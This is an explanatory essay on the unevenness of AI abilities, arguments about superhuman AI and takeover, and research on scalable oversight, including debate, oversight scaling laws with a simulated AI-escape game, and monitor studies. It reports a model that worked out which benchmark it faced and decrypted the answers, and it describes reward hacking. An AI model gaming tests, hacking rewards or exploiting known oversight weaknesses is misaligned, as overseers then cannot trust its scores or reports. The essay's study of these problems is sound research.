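One explanation is that developers can train models most effectively where a computer can check the answer. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can easily mark millions of attempts. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may increase unevenness, but they did not test this. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Astra a genuine advance after its release, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he expected it to perform best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

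The ARC-AGI-3 result fits this explanation, since a computer can easily tell whether a player has won. Epoch's test fits less obviously. A computer can also check whether a new training method works by using it and measuring the result, but each check requires an expensive experiment, so a model gets far fewer attempts to learn from than in mathematics. The cost of checking may therefore matter as much as whether checking is possible.

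Training data is another likely cause. Hendrycks and colleagues note that models do best at abilities that draw on vast amounts of text, such as general knowledge, reading and mathematics. But mathematics also has checkable answers, so we can't tell from models' high scores in it which cause matters more.

A small experiment shows how training on one task can leave gaps in the skills it uses. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small neural networks to predict the next state of an artificial board, which depended on the total in one of five slots and on information from earlier boards. A simple statistical readout of the networks' internal activity recovered the total they needed 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10% of the time. The networks had learned addition mainly where it helped with the prediction. Whether large models develop gaps in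 the same way is still untested.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) presents a mathematical theory in which training distributes a limited amount of optimization unequally across abilities. The theory predicts that making a model larger may not even out its abilities if the training goal stays narrow, but that training aimed at a neglected ability can revive it. It also predicts that researchers could forecast later unevenness from how concentrated the changes are early in training. The theory would be wrong if early concentration did not help with such forecasts, so this prediction is a useful test.

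Other weaknesses may come from how the models work. A language model does not normally update its parameters as people use it, so it forgets a conversation unless someone supplies the text again. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. Developers work around the problem by giving models very long inputs, notes and search tools. Such support can be very effective over the course of a game, as Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it won't be enough for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

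*Jagged Intelligence* attributes AI's unhumanlike errors to how language models learn, which is largely by predicting the next word, whereas people explore the world and care about the consequences of their actions. The Yale Review essay quotes Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, who argued in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Astra explored efficiently in ARC-AGI-3, which shows that a system that starts from language can learn to explore well. This doesn't refute LeCun and Browning's claim, because Astra's training also included reinforcement learning.

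### Is unevenness shrinking?

Many weaknesses that critics cited in 2025 have disappeared or become much smaller. The winner of the 2025 contest for ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, scored 24.03%, and the next year's winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models, and in September Astra reached at least 62.7%. On the original OSWorld, the best score rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, close to the human baseline of 72%.

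*AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) makes a similar case using SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that most people find easy. But Kirgis also describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. This took considerable skill, but not the skill the benchmark was meant to measure, so a rising score on a benchmark doesn't always mean the weakness it tests for has gone.

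Fixing an AI's weaknesses also doesn't make its profile more even when its strengths improve just as quickly. The two measurements of change over time conflict, because J fell between two versions of Gemini while the spread of the AGI scores rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Neither is strong evidence, since the first uses only two tasks and the second is capped at the level of a well-educated adult. TinyFish read the AI Index as showing that unevenness was not obviously shrinking.

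The choice of benchmarks adds a bias in each direction. ARC Prize looks for the remaining gap between AI and people, and designs a new test as models master the old one. If researchers keep searching for tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard, they will keep reporting weaknesses even if such tasks become rare. Developers, however, may train models for well-known tests, which makes weaknesses seem to disappear faster than they do. It would be fairer to fix a broad set of abilities in advance and give successive models new tests of each one, hard enough that strong performers don't reach the maximum score. Morris and colleagues left estimating J for real models to future research.

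Some expect AI abilities to remain uneven, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to repair its own weaknesses. Others doubt that lasting unevenness would matter much. In *The Shape of AI*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick discusses Tomas Pueyo's argument that AI is improving so much faster than people that even its relatively weak abilities will eventually exceed theirs. Mollick thinks the argument underestimates how uneven AI is and doesn't fully account for how work gets done.

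Both views are compatible with constant unevenness. In the example at the start, model X is worse than the average person at visual reasoning. Model Z has the same 3 SD gap between its abilities, but it equals the average person at visual reasoning and is far better at mathematics, so it dominates the average person on these two tests. A person with unusually good visual reasoning would still beat Z at that task.

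## Do arguments about superhuman AI fail without a single scale?

Several well-known arguments about superhuman AI describe machines becoming "more intelligent" than people, as if intelligence were one quantity. They use this single scale in different ways, and some don't need it. Some critics nonetheless say the arguments fail because intelligence isn't one quantity.

### Three arguments and where they use a scale

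The narrow-range argument appears in Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*. In everyday life, people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky draws a longer line that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other, and continues a long way to the right. All human brains have the same parts, Yudkowsky reasons, so they differ from one another in design far less than they differ from a chimpanzee's. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes AI making a similar climb, from far below a human baseline to parity and then far beyond it. As an argument about AI:

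1. Minds lie on a line, and all humans occupy a short stretch of it.
2. AI is moving along the line and will not slow down when it reaches that stretch.
3. Therefore AI will pass quickly from below the least intelligent human to above the most intelligent one.

Premise 1 requires a line that shows distances as well as order, because calling a stretch "short" is meaningless unless a unit of intelligence is the same size all along the line. Premise 2 requires AI to be on the same line as animals and people.

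The design argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

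1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
2. A better designer can build a designer better than itself, which can do the same in turn.
3. Machines that are far better at design will also be far better at other things that matter to people.
4. Therefore, unless something stops the process, machines will far exceed people at those things.

Premise 2 requires a measure of design ability, but not of intelligence. Premise 3 requires other abilities to rise with design ability. Good's definition makes this premise easy to miss, because a machine that surpasses people at everything surpasses them at any particular ability.

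The ape argument starts from humans' power over other species. The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem.

1. Humans control what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees.
2. They have this control because they are more intelligent.
3. Machines will be more intelligent than humans.
4. Therefore machines will control what happens to humans.

This argument is valid only if "more intelligent" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If humans surpass apes in one set of abilities and machines surpass humans in another, the conclusion does not follow.

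### What the critics reject

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) writes that intelligence is not a single dimension, "so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." He compares Bostrom's graph of rising intelligence to the old ladder of evolution and challenges readers to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a gorilla. Calculators and search engines already surpass people in some ways, so Kelly expects AI to produce many alien kinds of mind, each better than humans at some things but none better at everything.

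Nobody has ranked Kelly's eight animals by intelligence. For non-human primates, however, one overall ranking matched about 85% of the pairwise rankings that Deaner and colleagues collected, so at least one group of animals can be partly ranked on a single scale.

Kelly also argues from engineering that no design can be the best at everything, so a general mind will always lose to specialised ones. This is plausible when resources are fixed, but developers can also spend more. If improving one ability usually weakened another, some benchmark scores should correlate negatively, but all pairs of Zhu's twelve benchmarks correlated positively. Trade-offs could still exist among models of the same size and cost. Even so, a large general model can outperform a person at many tasks without being the best possible machine for any of them.

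The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that AI need not pass through a humanlike stage. She uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people in some areas and falls well short in others. Today's chatbots are examples, and she observes that developers would have to "dumb down" some of the chatbots' skills to match an ordinary person's. Someone waiting for humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is near could therefore get no warning.

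*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) builds on Schneider's view. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and an intelligence is more general the wider its range of goals and environments. On this definition, generality comes in degrees but has a huge number of dimensions. One way of weighting them might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible way would give a very different score, and neither score would be right independently of the method chosen.

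They also think "human level" is a poor standard because people revise it whenever machines reach it, as they did after computers mastered chess, and because it is built around what humans happen to do well. A dolphin could devise an intelligence test that every human would fail. Humans learn language easily, but they have small working memories and read slowly.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument shows that no exact, neutral ranking of all minds exists, but it still allows some rankings. They themselves say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". When every reasonable weighting gives the same order, the choice of weighting doesn't matter. However, they expect people to keep some advantages over machines as long as the two have different architectures.

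The same view counts against dismissing AI because of its strange mistakes. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people see no change, yet an image classifier labels it as something else. If intelligence were a single scale, one such error might seem to prove that the system is far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence.

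### How each side reads the same data

Researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about what intelligence is. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe two poles. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity that different systems have to different degrees. Pluralists hold that it consists of many capacities that make sense only in their own contexts. Many researchers fall in between, and few state their position.

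| Observation or question | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models improve at many tasks | They are approaching general intelligence | They are getting better at the tasks researchers chose |
| An ability appears suddenly in larger models | Greater size produced a new capacity | A pass-or-fail test made gradual progress look sudden |
| A model fails at long-term planning | Engineers can add the missing part | Its way of working differs fundamentally from ours |
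| What is the main danger? | A superintelligent system | Harms that differ from one use to another |
| What should governments regulate? | General capability | Particular applications |

A test can make steady improvement look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to solve a problem. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it solves 0.1% of problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. But this doesn't favour pluralism, because a single general capacity could also improve steadily.

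Realists commonly express their view in a formula. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ)V(π, μ)

V is how well the agent does in environment μ, w is the weight given to that environment, and the sum runs over all the environments considered. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition also concerns success across environments, but they deny that any choice of w is correct, so much of the dispute is about the weights.

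If pluralism means that each animal's abilities make sense only in its own niche, every species that survives counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one species from another. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists instead ask about relations between systems, such as how dangerous one is to another. People arguing about superhuman AI can ask the same question without ranking the systems by intelligence.

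A person's view of intelligence also doesn't determine which risks they should worry about. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, calls intelligence "highly multi-dimensional" and still argues that AI could permanently disempower humanity.

### Could a machine be larger than a person?

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017) parodies objections like Kelly's by "proving" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, weight or volume, and people differ in all of them. The paper adds that any future machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, as machines are today.

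The conclusion is absurd because a container ship is larger than a person on every ordinary measure of size, and we don't need to weight height against volume to say so. Calling one thing superior to another can therefore be meaningful even when the comparison has many dimensions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes the same point with houses, which differ in many ways, but a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack.

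The parody leaves open whether AI will come to resemble a container ship or a lamp post, which is taller than a person but much thinner. Size also has only a few dimensions, and they are related by geometry, so doubling every length multiplies volume by eight. There is no fixed list of abilities, and no similar law relates them. Kelly's prediction that no single system will do everything better than people could still be right, but it needs evidence about AI.

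*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, uses the parody to defend the narrow-range argument. It proposes that AI will count as AGI when people can no longer find anything humans do better. But it concedes that adult humans don't surpass chimpanzees in every respect, and argues that chimpanzees' advantages stopped mattering once humans could reshape the world. If so, AI could be dangerous without meeting the essay's definition of AGI.

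### The abilities that confer power

Carlsmith's definition of the systems to worry about doesn't assume a single scale of intelligence. They need only outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering or persuasion. A system could meet this definition and still be very bad at reading clocks or choosing a route through a forest canopy.

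Even after leaving out irrelevant abilities, we still have to decide how to combine the rest. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives an example with three kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. A being with scores of 0, 42 and 98 has a total of 140, slightly more than the 135 of a being with 45 on each. The uneven being is therefore more powerful if power depends on the total. But if power requires all three abilities, we should multiply the scores, which leaves the uneven being with no power. For example, a brilliant scientist with no grasp of other people's intentions might lose control of its laboratory to someone more balanced.

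A system can sometimes work around a weakness. In a reply to the AGI Friday essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran compares this to people turning on the light when they enter a dark room. Easwaran expects capable AI to avoid many of the things it does badly, but to run into some of them when it attempts something very large. On this view, AI could still threaten human survival, though more erratically than in stories where it solves every problem smoothly.

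Power also depends on how much room there is to outperform people. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that no machine can beat the best humans at noughts and crosses, because they already play it perfectly. Chaos may keep AI from forecasting the weather much further ahead than people can. There is more room in contests, where even a small advantage over an opponent can decide the outcome. Several of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, including strategy and persuasion, involve opponents.

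### The last ability to reach human level

Unevenness may even make AI more formidable by the time it matches people in every ability. If a system's abilities all rise together but from different starting points, then when the weakest reaches the human average, the others will already be above it. Model Z, for example, was far ahead of the average person in mathematics by the time it equalled them at visual reasoning.

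The size of the lead depends on how much the system's abilities vary. Suppose a system has ten abilities whose levels, measured in human standard deviations, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. Its weakest ability will typically be about 2.3 human standard deviations below its own average. When that weakest ability reaches the human average, the system's average ability is about 2.3 standard deviations above the human average, and its strongest is about 4.6 above. With a hundred abilities, those figures rise to about 3.8 and 7.5.

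This argument agrees with Schneider's view. AI need not go through a period of being roughly human-level at everything, because a system with no subhuman weaknesses would already be superhuman at most things. In the discussion below *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, the post's author complains that AI is as good as experts at one task and useless at another. A commenter asks how long it will be before AI is vastly better than the experts at the first task and merely much better at the second.

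The argument's weak point is its assumption that every ability keeps rising. GPT-4 and GPT-5, released more than two years apart, both scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. If even one ability stays below the human level, AI will never match people at everything. The longer the list of abilities, the more likely it is to include one that lags far behind. The argument is about what AI will be like if it catches up everywhere, not whether or when it will.

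A weakness that looks fundamental may also not last. As an example of AI's inhuman abilities, the same post said that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. OpenAI released its o3 model the next day, and a commenter reported that it did the task correctly.

### Does AI cross the human range quickly?

The narrow-range argument depends most on a single scale, and its original form fails without one because the distances between minds depend on which ability we measure. In physics, the chimpanzee and the village idiot are both near zero and Einstein is far above them, but all three may be close together in recognising objects by sight. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right, which is a reasonable objection if the scale measures ability in physics.

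Yudkowsky's evidence is about how brains are designed, not what they can do. Chalmers (2010) suggests in *The Singularity* that relatively small differences in design ability can have large results, such as the difference between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person. AI developers are also not building a series of ape brains, so they could take many years to get from the performance of one brain to that of another with a similar design.

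The part of the line beyond Einstein also needs a definition. The AI researcher Julian Togelius objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that a system can have without limit. He points out that nobody can score 500 on an IQ test, however many questions they get right (Togelius, 2023). IQ scores rank people against one another. On the usual scale, fewer than one person in 70 billion would score 200, and far fewer than 70 billion people are alive.

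We can rebuild the argument for one ability at a time. The time AI takes to cross the human range on that ability is the width of the range divided by the speed of progress. Suppose the range is four standard deviations wide, which covers about 95% of people, and AI gains one standard deviation a year on every ability. Each crossing takes four years. If the system's strongest ability is six standard deviations ahead of its weakest, its strongest ability enters the human range ten years before its weakest leaves it. For two of those years, its strongest ability is above the range while its weakest is still below it.

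A line is still a fair summary if the entire process is short. One commenter on the post about scale graphs expects AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. Some recent gains have been very fast, as on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But the unchanged memory scores show that abilities improve at different speeds, so the rebuilt argument needs a new premise about how fast each relevant ability is improving, which the diagram of mice and Einsteins doesn't supply.

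### Can better designers keep building better designers?

The design argument holds up much better if there is no single scale, as Chalmers showed by restating it without the concept of intelligence. Let G be any ability that can be compared between systems, such as programming, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. G amplifies itself if people can build a system with more G than they have, and if every increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′.

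Suppose people can build a system with δ times their own G. That system can build one with δ² times as much as people have, and after n generations the level is at least δⁿ times the human one. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10% per generation, G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

The dispute over which of these is more realistic is about growth, and it would remain even if intelligence were a single number. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are implausible. Yudkowsky takes an explosion seriously, but he describes the returns from reinvesting cognitive ability as an open problem and has called for research on them. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle,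 but still finds proportionate gains plausible.

The argument does need a sensible scale for G. Chalmers admits that someone can make an explosion disappear by changing the units, for example by using logarithms, which turn repeated 10% gains into equal steps. A sensible scale is easier to choose for a specific ability than for intelligence. If G is the speed at which a system completes a fixed programming project to a fixed standard, "twice as fast" has a clear meaning.

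Designing AI takes several abilities, and the weakest can hold back the rest. Suppose writing code and running experiments takes 80% of the time in a research project and coming up with ideas takes 20%. Even if AI makes the first part instantaneous, the project goes only five times faster. This matters because the models Epoch AI tested could run experiments but fell far short of a method that people had invented. Kelly adds that some experiments take a fixed amount of time, however fast the AI thinks. "Better at design" must therefore mean better at the whole job.

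Chalmers's argument must also connect the ability to design systems to other abilities. He uses H for an ability people care about, such as doing science or waging war, and requires that large enough increases in G bring increases in H. This correlation needs to hold only within some type of system that designers can keep building. The strong correlations between benchmarks suggest that language models may be such a type, at least for the abilities the benchmarks cover.

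The designer may not need H itself. Good programmers can build a chess program that plays far better than they do, so it may be enough that being good at design makes the designer able to create systems with H. This works best when the designer can tell whether it has succeeded. Programmers can check a chess program by whether it wins games, but there is no comparable test of whether a machine has become wise.

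A reader commenting on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* thinks that treating intelligence as a bundle of abilities makes arguments for an intelligence explosion only "slightly weaker". That seems right for abilities closely tied to programming and research. But an AI that improves at those may not improve at others, such as political judgement, and this could be a serious gap in the arguments.

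### Are humans to machines as apes are to humans?

Much of the research on general factors has little bearing on the ape argument, because g describes differences among individuals of one species, whereas the ape argument concerns whatever separates humans from chimpanzees. *General intelligence* compares this to building the first aeroplane, where one should ask how birds fly at all instead of looking for a factor that explains why some pigeons fly better than others.

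The comparisons between children and chimpanzees cast doubt on premise 2, because they fit the hypothesis that humans' main advantage is learning from one another. AI Impacts likewise argues that most of people's power comes from shared knowledge and coordination.

If that is right, a machine somewhat more intelligent than one person still faces a whole society, so it does not have the advantage over humans that humans have over apes. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and AI Impacts points out that this was so even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. The machine should also be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, whose capability rises as the tools improve.

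This doesn't make machines harmless. AI Impacts thinks they are probably better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, the same advantages humans have over apes. A large group of such systems could be more powerful than a comparison of individual minds would suggest. But their power would also depend on what people let them do. A machine with no legal rights, whose earnings go to its owner, can't gain influence the way a talented person can.

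Carlsmith calls the ape argument "suggestive, but far from airtight" and gives two more reasons for doubt. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so greater intelligence is not enough for control. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape many aspects of the machines they build, though that control may prove inadequate.

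For the ape argument to work, machines would therefore have to surpass human society, including its tools, at the abilities that bring power, have enough freedom to use those abilities, and use them against people's wishes. Good recognised the last condition in 1965, in a sentence that Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

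Carlsmith's argument has six premises, including that developers will have strong incentives to build such systems and that some of these systems will seek power in unintended ways. None of the premises requires a single scale of intelligence. In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

The animal evidence also weakens the argument that people will stay in control because they will always be better than machines at something. Chimpanzees far outperformed young children at using a stick to reach a reward, but that skill gives them no control over what happens to their forests.

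## How does the chance of successful oversight change as the capability gap grows?

The argument that weaker overseers must fail has three premises:

1. An overseer must be able to tell a system's good work from its bad work.
2. Telling good work from bad takes about as much ability as doing the work.
3. The system is better at the work than the overseer.
4. Therefore the overseer cannot oversee the system reliably.

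Training can make the problem worse. If a developer rewards an AI system whenever the overseer approves its work, the system may learn to win approval for bad work, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, warn that people may be unable to evaluate even slightly superhuman AI accurately, and that training could then exploit their errors. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.)

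### When is checking easier than producing?

The standard reply is to reject premise 2, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. For example, you can check a sudoku in a minute even if it took an hour to solve.

The reply holds for formal proofs, which spell out every step in a language a computer can read. A checking program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It needs no mathematical insight, so it can check a proof that no human could have found. People still have to make sure that the theorem as stated matches what they wanted to prove.

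The reply fails for long plans with delayed results. Suppose an AI system proposes a 20-year plan for a country's electricity grid. The country will have spent the money before the results are in. To judge the plan beforehand, an overseer has to predict what each part of it will do, which takes most of the skill needed to write a good plan. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists long-term planning and experiment design among the tasks where correctness is hard to verify directly.

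Many tasks fall between these two. Elasky and colleagues tested models on programming problems and visual puzzles. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems judged 76–91% of proposed answers correctly. An overseer that approved every answer would have been right about as often as the solver, so the models had some skill at checking, but they still made many mistakes.

Checking an answer can also require solving the problem. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a judge had to decide whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Finding a mistake in the reasoning did not settle this, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer, so the judge might still have to work out the answer independently.

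### Turning a gap into odds

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker overseers supervise more capable systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often such methods succeed at a given gap in general capability between the overseer and the system. They treated oversight as a game that either the overseer or the overseen system wins.

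Their model uses Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. If the overseer has a rating of Eₒ and the overseen system has a rating of Eₛ, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Eₛ − Eₒ)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 200 points behind, it wins 24% of the time, and if it is 400 points behind, about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one oversight game. For each model's general rating, Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They admit this measure is imperfect, partly because it may reflect what people like as well as what models can do.

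The next step connects the two kinds of rating. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages:

- **Flat:** below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. A toddler can't win at chess.
- **Rising:** above that level, skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability.
- **Flat again:** eventually there is nothing left to gain, as in noughts and crosses.

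The first test used a simple game in which players take turns counting up by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings showed all three stages, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

In the rising stage, the slope is how many points of skill at the game a model gains for each point of general ability. The slope can differ between the overseer and the overseen system, because catching mistakes and getting away with them are different skills. Suppose an overseer with a general rating of 1200 is evenly matched in some game with a system that is also rated 1200. If it then faces a system rated 1600, its chance of winning depends on how much the extra 400 points help the system in that game.

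| Slope for the overseen system | Gap in skill at the game | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 24% |
| 1 | 400 | 9% |
| 2 | 800 | 1% |

The overseer's slope matters when both the overseer and the system improve. Suppose the slope is 1 for the overseer and 0.5 for the system, and both gain another 400 points of general ability. The gap in general ability is still 400 points, but the overseer has gained 400 points of skill at the game and the system only 200, so the overseer's chance of winning rises from 24% to 50%.

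### Results for four kinds of oversight

Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four games. One was debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, hoping that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Two AI debaters, the systems being overseen, had to argue for opposite answers to the same question. They took turns over three rounds, and each could see everything said so far. An AI judge, the overseer, then read the transcript and chose a winner. When the question was about an article, the judge could not read the article.

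The other three games were openly adversarial. The second was Mafia, in which a group tries to identify a hidden opponent. In the third, the overseer checked computer programs for deliberate faults. In the fourth, it tried to stop an AI system from escaping human control in a simulated story.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Success at an overall gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
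| Social deduction | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Inspecting programs | Both sides improved, overseen systems faster | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | Overseers improved, overseen systems hardly at all | 9.4% |

These success rates are for chains of oversight, not for a single overseer facing a system 400 points above it. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Every step must succeed, so the researchers multiplied together the success rates of the individual steps. They reported the result for whichever number of steps, from 1 to 20, gave the highest overall chance of success.

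Chains help only when the game favours the overseer. Suppose both slopes are 1, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability. Against a system 400 points above it in general ability, the overseer loses that advantage and wins 50% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them creates two steps, each with a 200-point advantage for the overseeing side. Each step then succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Using three equal steps would lower the overall chance to 56%. If the game gives the overseer no initial advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

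At a capability gap of 400, debate's 51.7% success rate was barely better than chance. Engels and colleagues note that a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other games.

The slopes are better evidence that the same overall gap can give very different odds on different tasks. Greater general ability helped overseers more than overseen systems in three of the games, but it helped overseen systems more in program inspection. More capable systems won that game more often because they more often produced a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working fault from the overseer.

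The success rates are rough estimates for several reasons. The general ratings of the models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the researchers could not observe a gap as large as 400. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they acted as adversaries only because they were instructed to. Multiplying the success rates of the steps also assumes that the steps are independent, which would be wrong if the models in a chain made the same mistakes.

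A high success rate may also be too low if oversight has to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which a single failure means permanent loss of control. If each round succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of no failures drops below half after seven rounds. At 99%, it drops below half after 69 rounds.

### Does oversight skill follow general ability?

The model assumes that a generally more capable AI is at least as good an overseer. In October 2026, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis) tested oversight skill directly. Small AI models handled office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. Before each irreversible action, an overseer saw everything the worker had done so far and could let the action proceed or replace it. The overseer could replace only one action per task and wasn't told whether the worker would fail.

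To score an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention, replaced the worker's action and let the worker finish the task five times. They compared the success rate with that of five attempts that continued from the worker's original action, which separates the effect of the intervention from the worker's chance of recovering by itself. They also subtracted five points for each interruption. Each overseer saw the same 87 runs, 62 of which were heading for failure.

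| Overseer | Net improvement in success rate (points) | Average tokens written per check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 1,008 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model whose parameters anyone can download, was statistically tied for first place. It was also one of the workers, so some of the failures it prevented were by another copy of itself. The two leaders wrote much more at each check than the others, so part of their advantage may have come from the extra writing.

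GPT-6.1 Sol came last, although it was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards. When it was given a complete run and told that the run had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points for its live interventions on the same runs. It tended to intervene early and make the worker read a document or an order, which did not prevent the worker from making the same mistake later.

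The study shows that a model's skill at explaining failures can be a poor guide to its skill at preventing them. It doesn't show that a small model can oversee a much stronger one, because the workers were small models making honest mistakes and none of the most capable models took part as live overseers. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, September 2026) tested nine older AI monitors and detected no link between a monitor's capability and how far its accuracy fell below the best its evidence allowed. With so few monitors, it could have detected only a strong link.

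Engels and colleagues, by contrast, found that models tended to be better overseers when they had higher general ability. The two findings could both be true if general ability matters a lot across a wide range of models, while effort and method matter more among models that are all competent. Either way, developers should test how well a model oversees instead of relying on its general score.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

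An overseer may also be able to train a stronger system whose work it can't fully check. In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weak model labels a set of examples and a stronger model trains on those labels. Some of the labels are wrong, but researchers hope the strong model will learn the task itself instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

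gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student is the strong model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it matches the ceiling.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested two pairs of models on classifying text when the kind of data changed. Plain training on weak labels recovered 11% of the gap between the weak teacher's accuracy and the strong model's ceiling for one pair, and 30% for the other. A new method that combined three weak teachers recovered 75% and 86%. Because the gaps were small, these large percentages reflect small gains in accuracy. For the first pair, the teacher was 68.2% accurate and the ceiling was 72.2%, so the new method raised accuracy only from 68.6% to 71.1%.

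A smaller gap seems to help. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a teacher of the same size than with a teacher of 1.5 billion. But the larger teacher was probably also better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. Larger students also tended to improve more. A 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter teacher gained more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, but the teacher's size again changed along with the gap.

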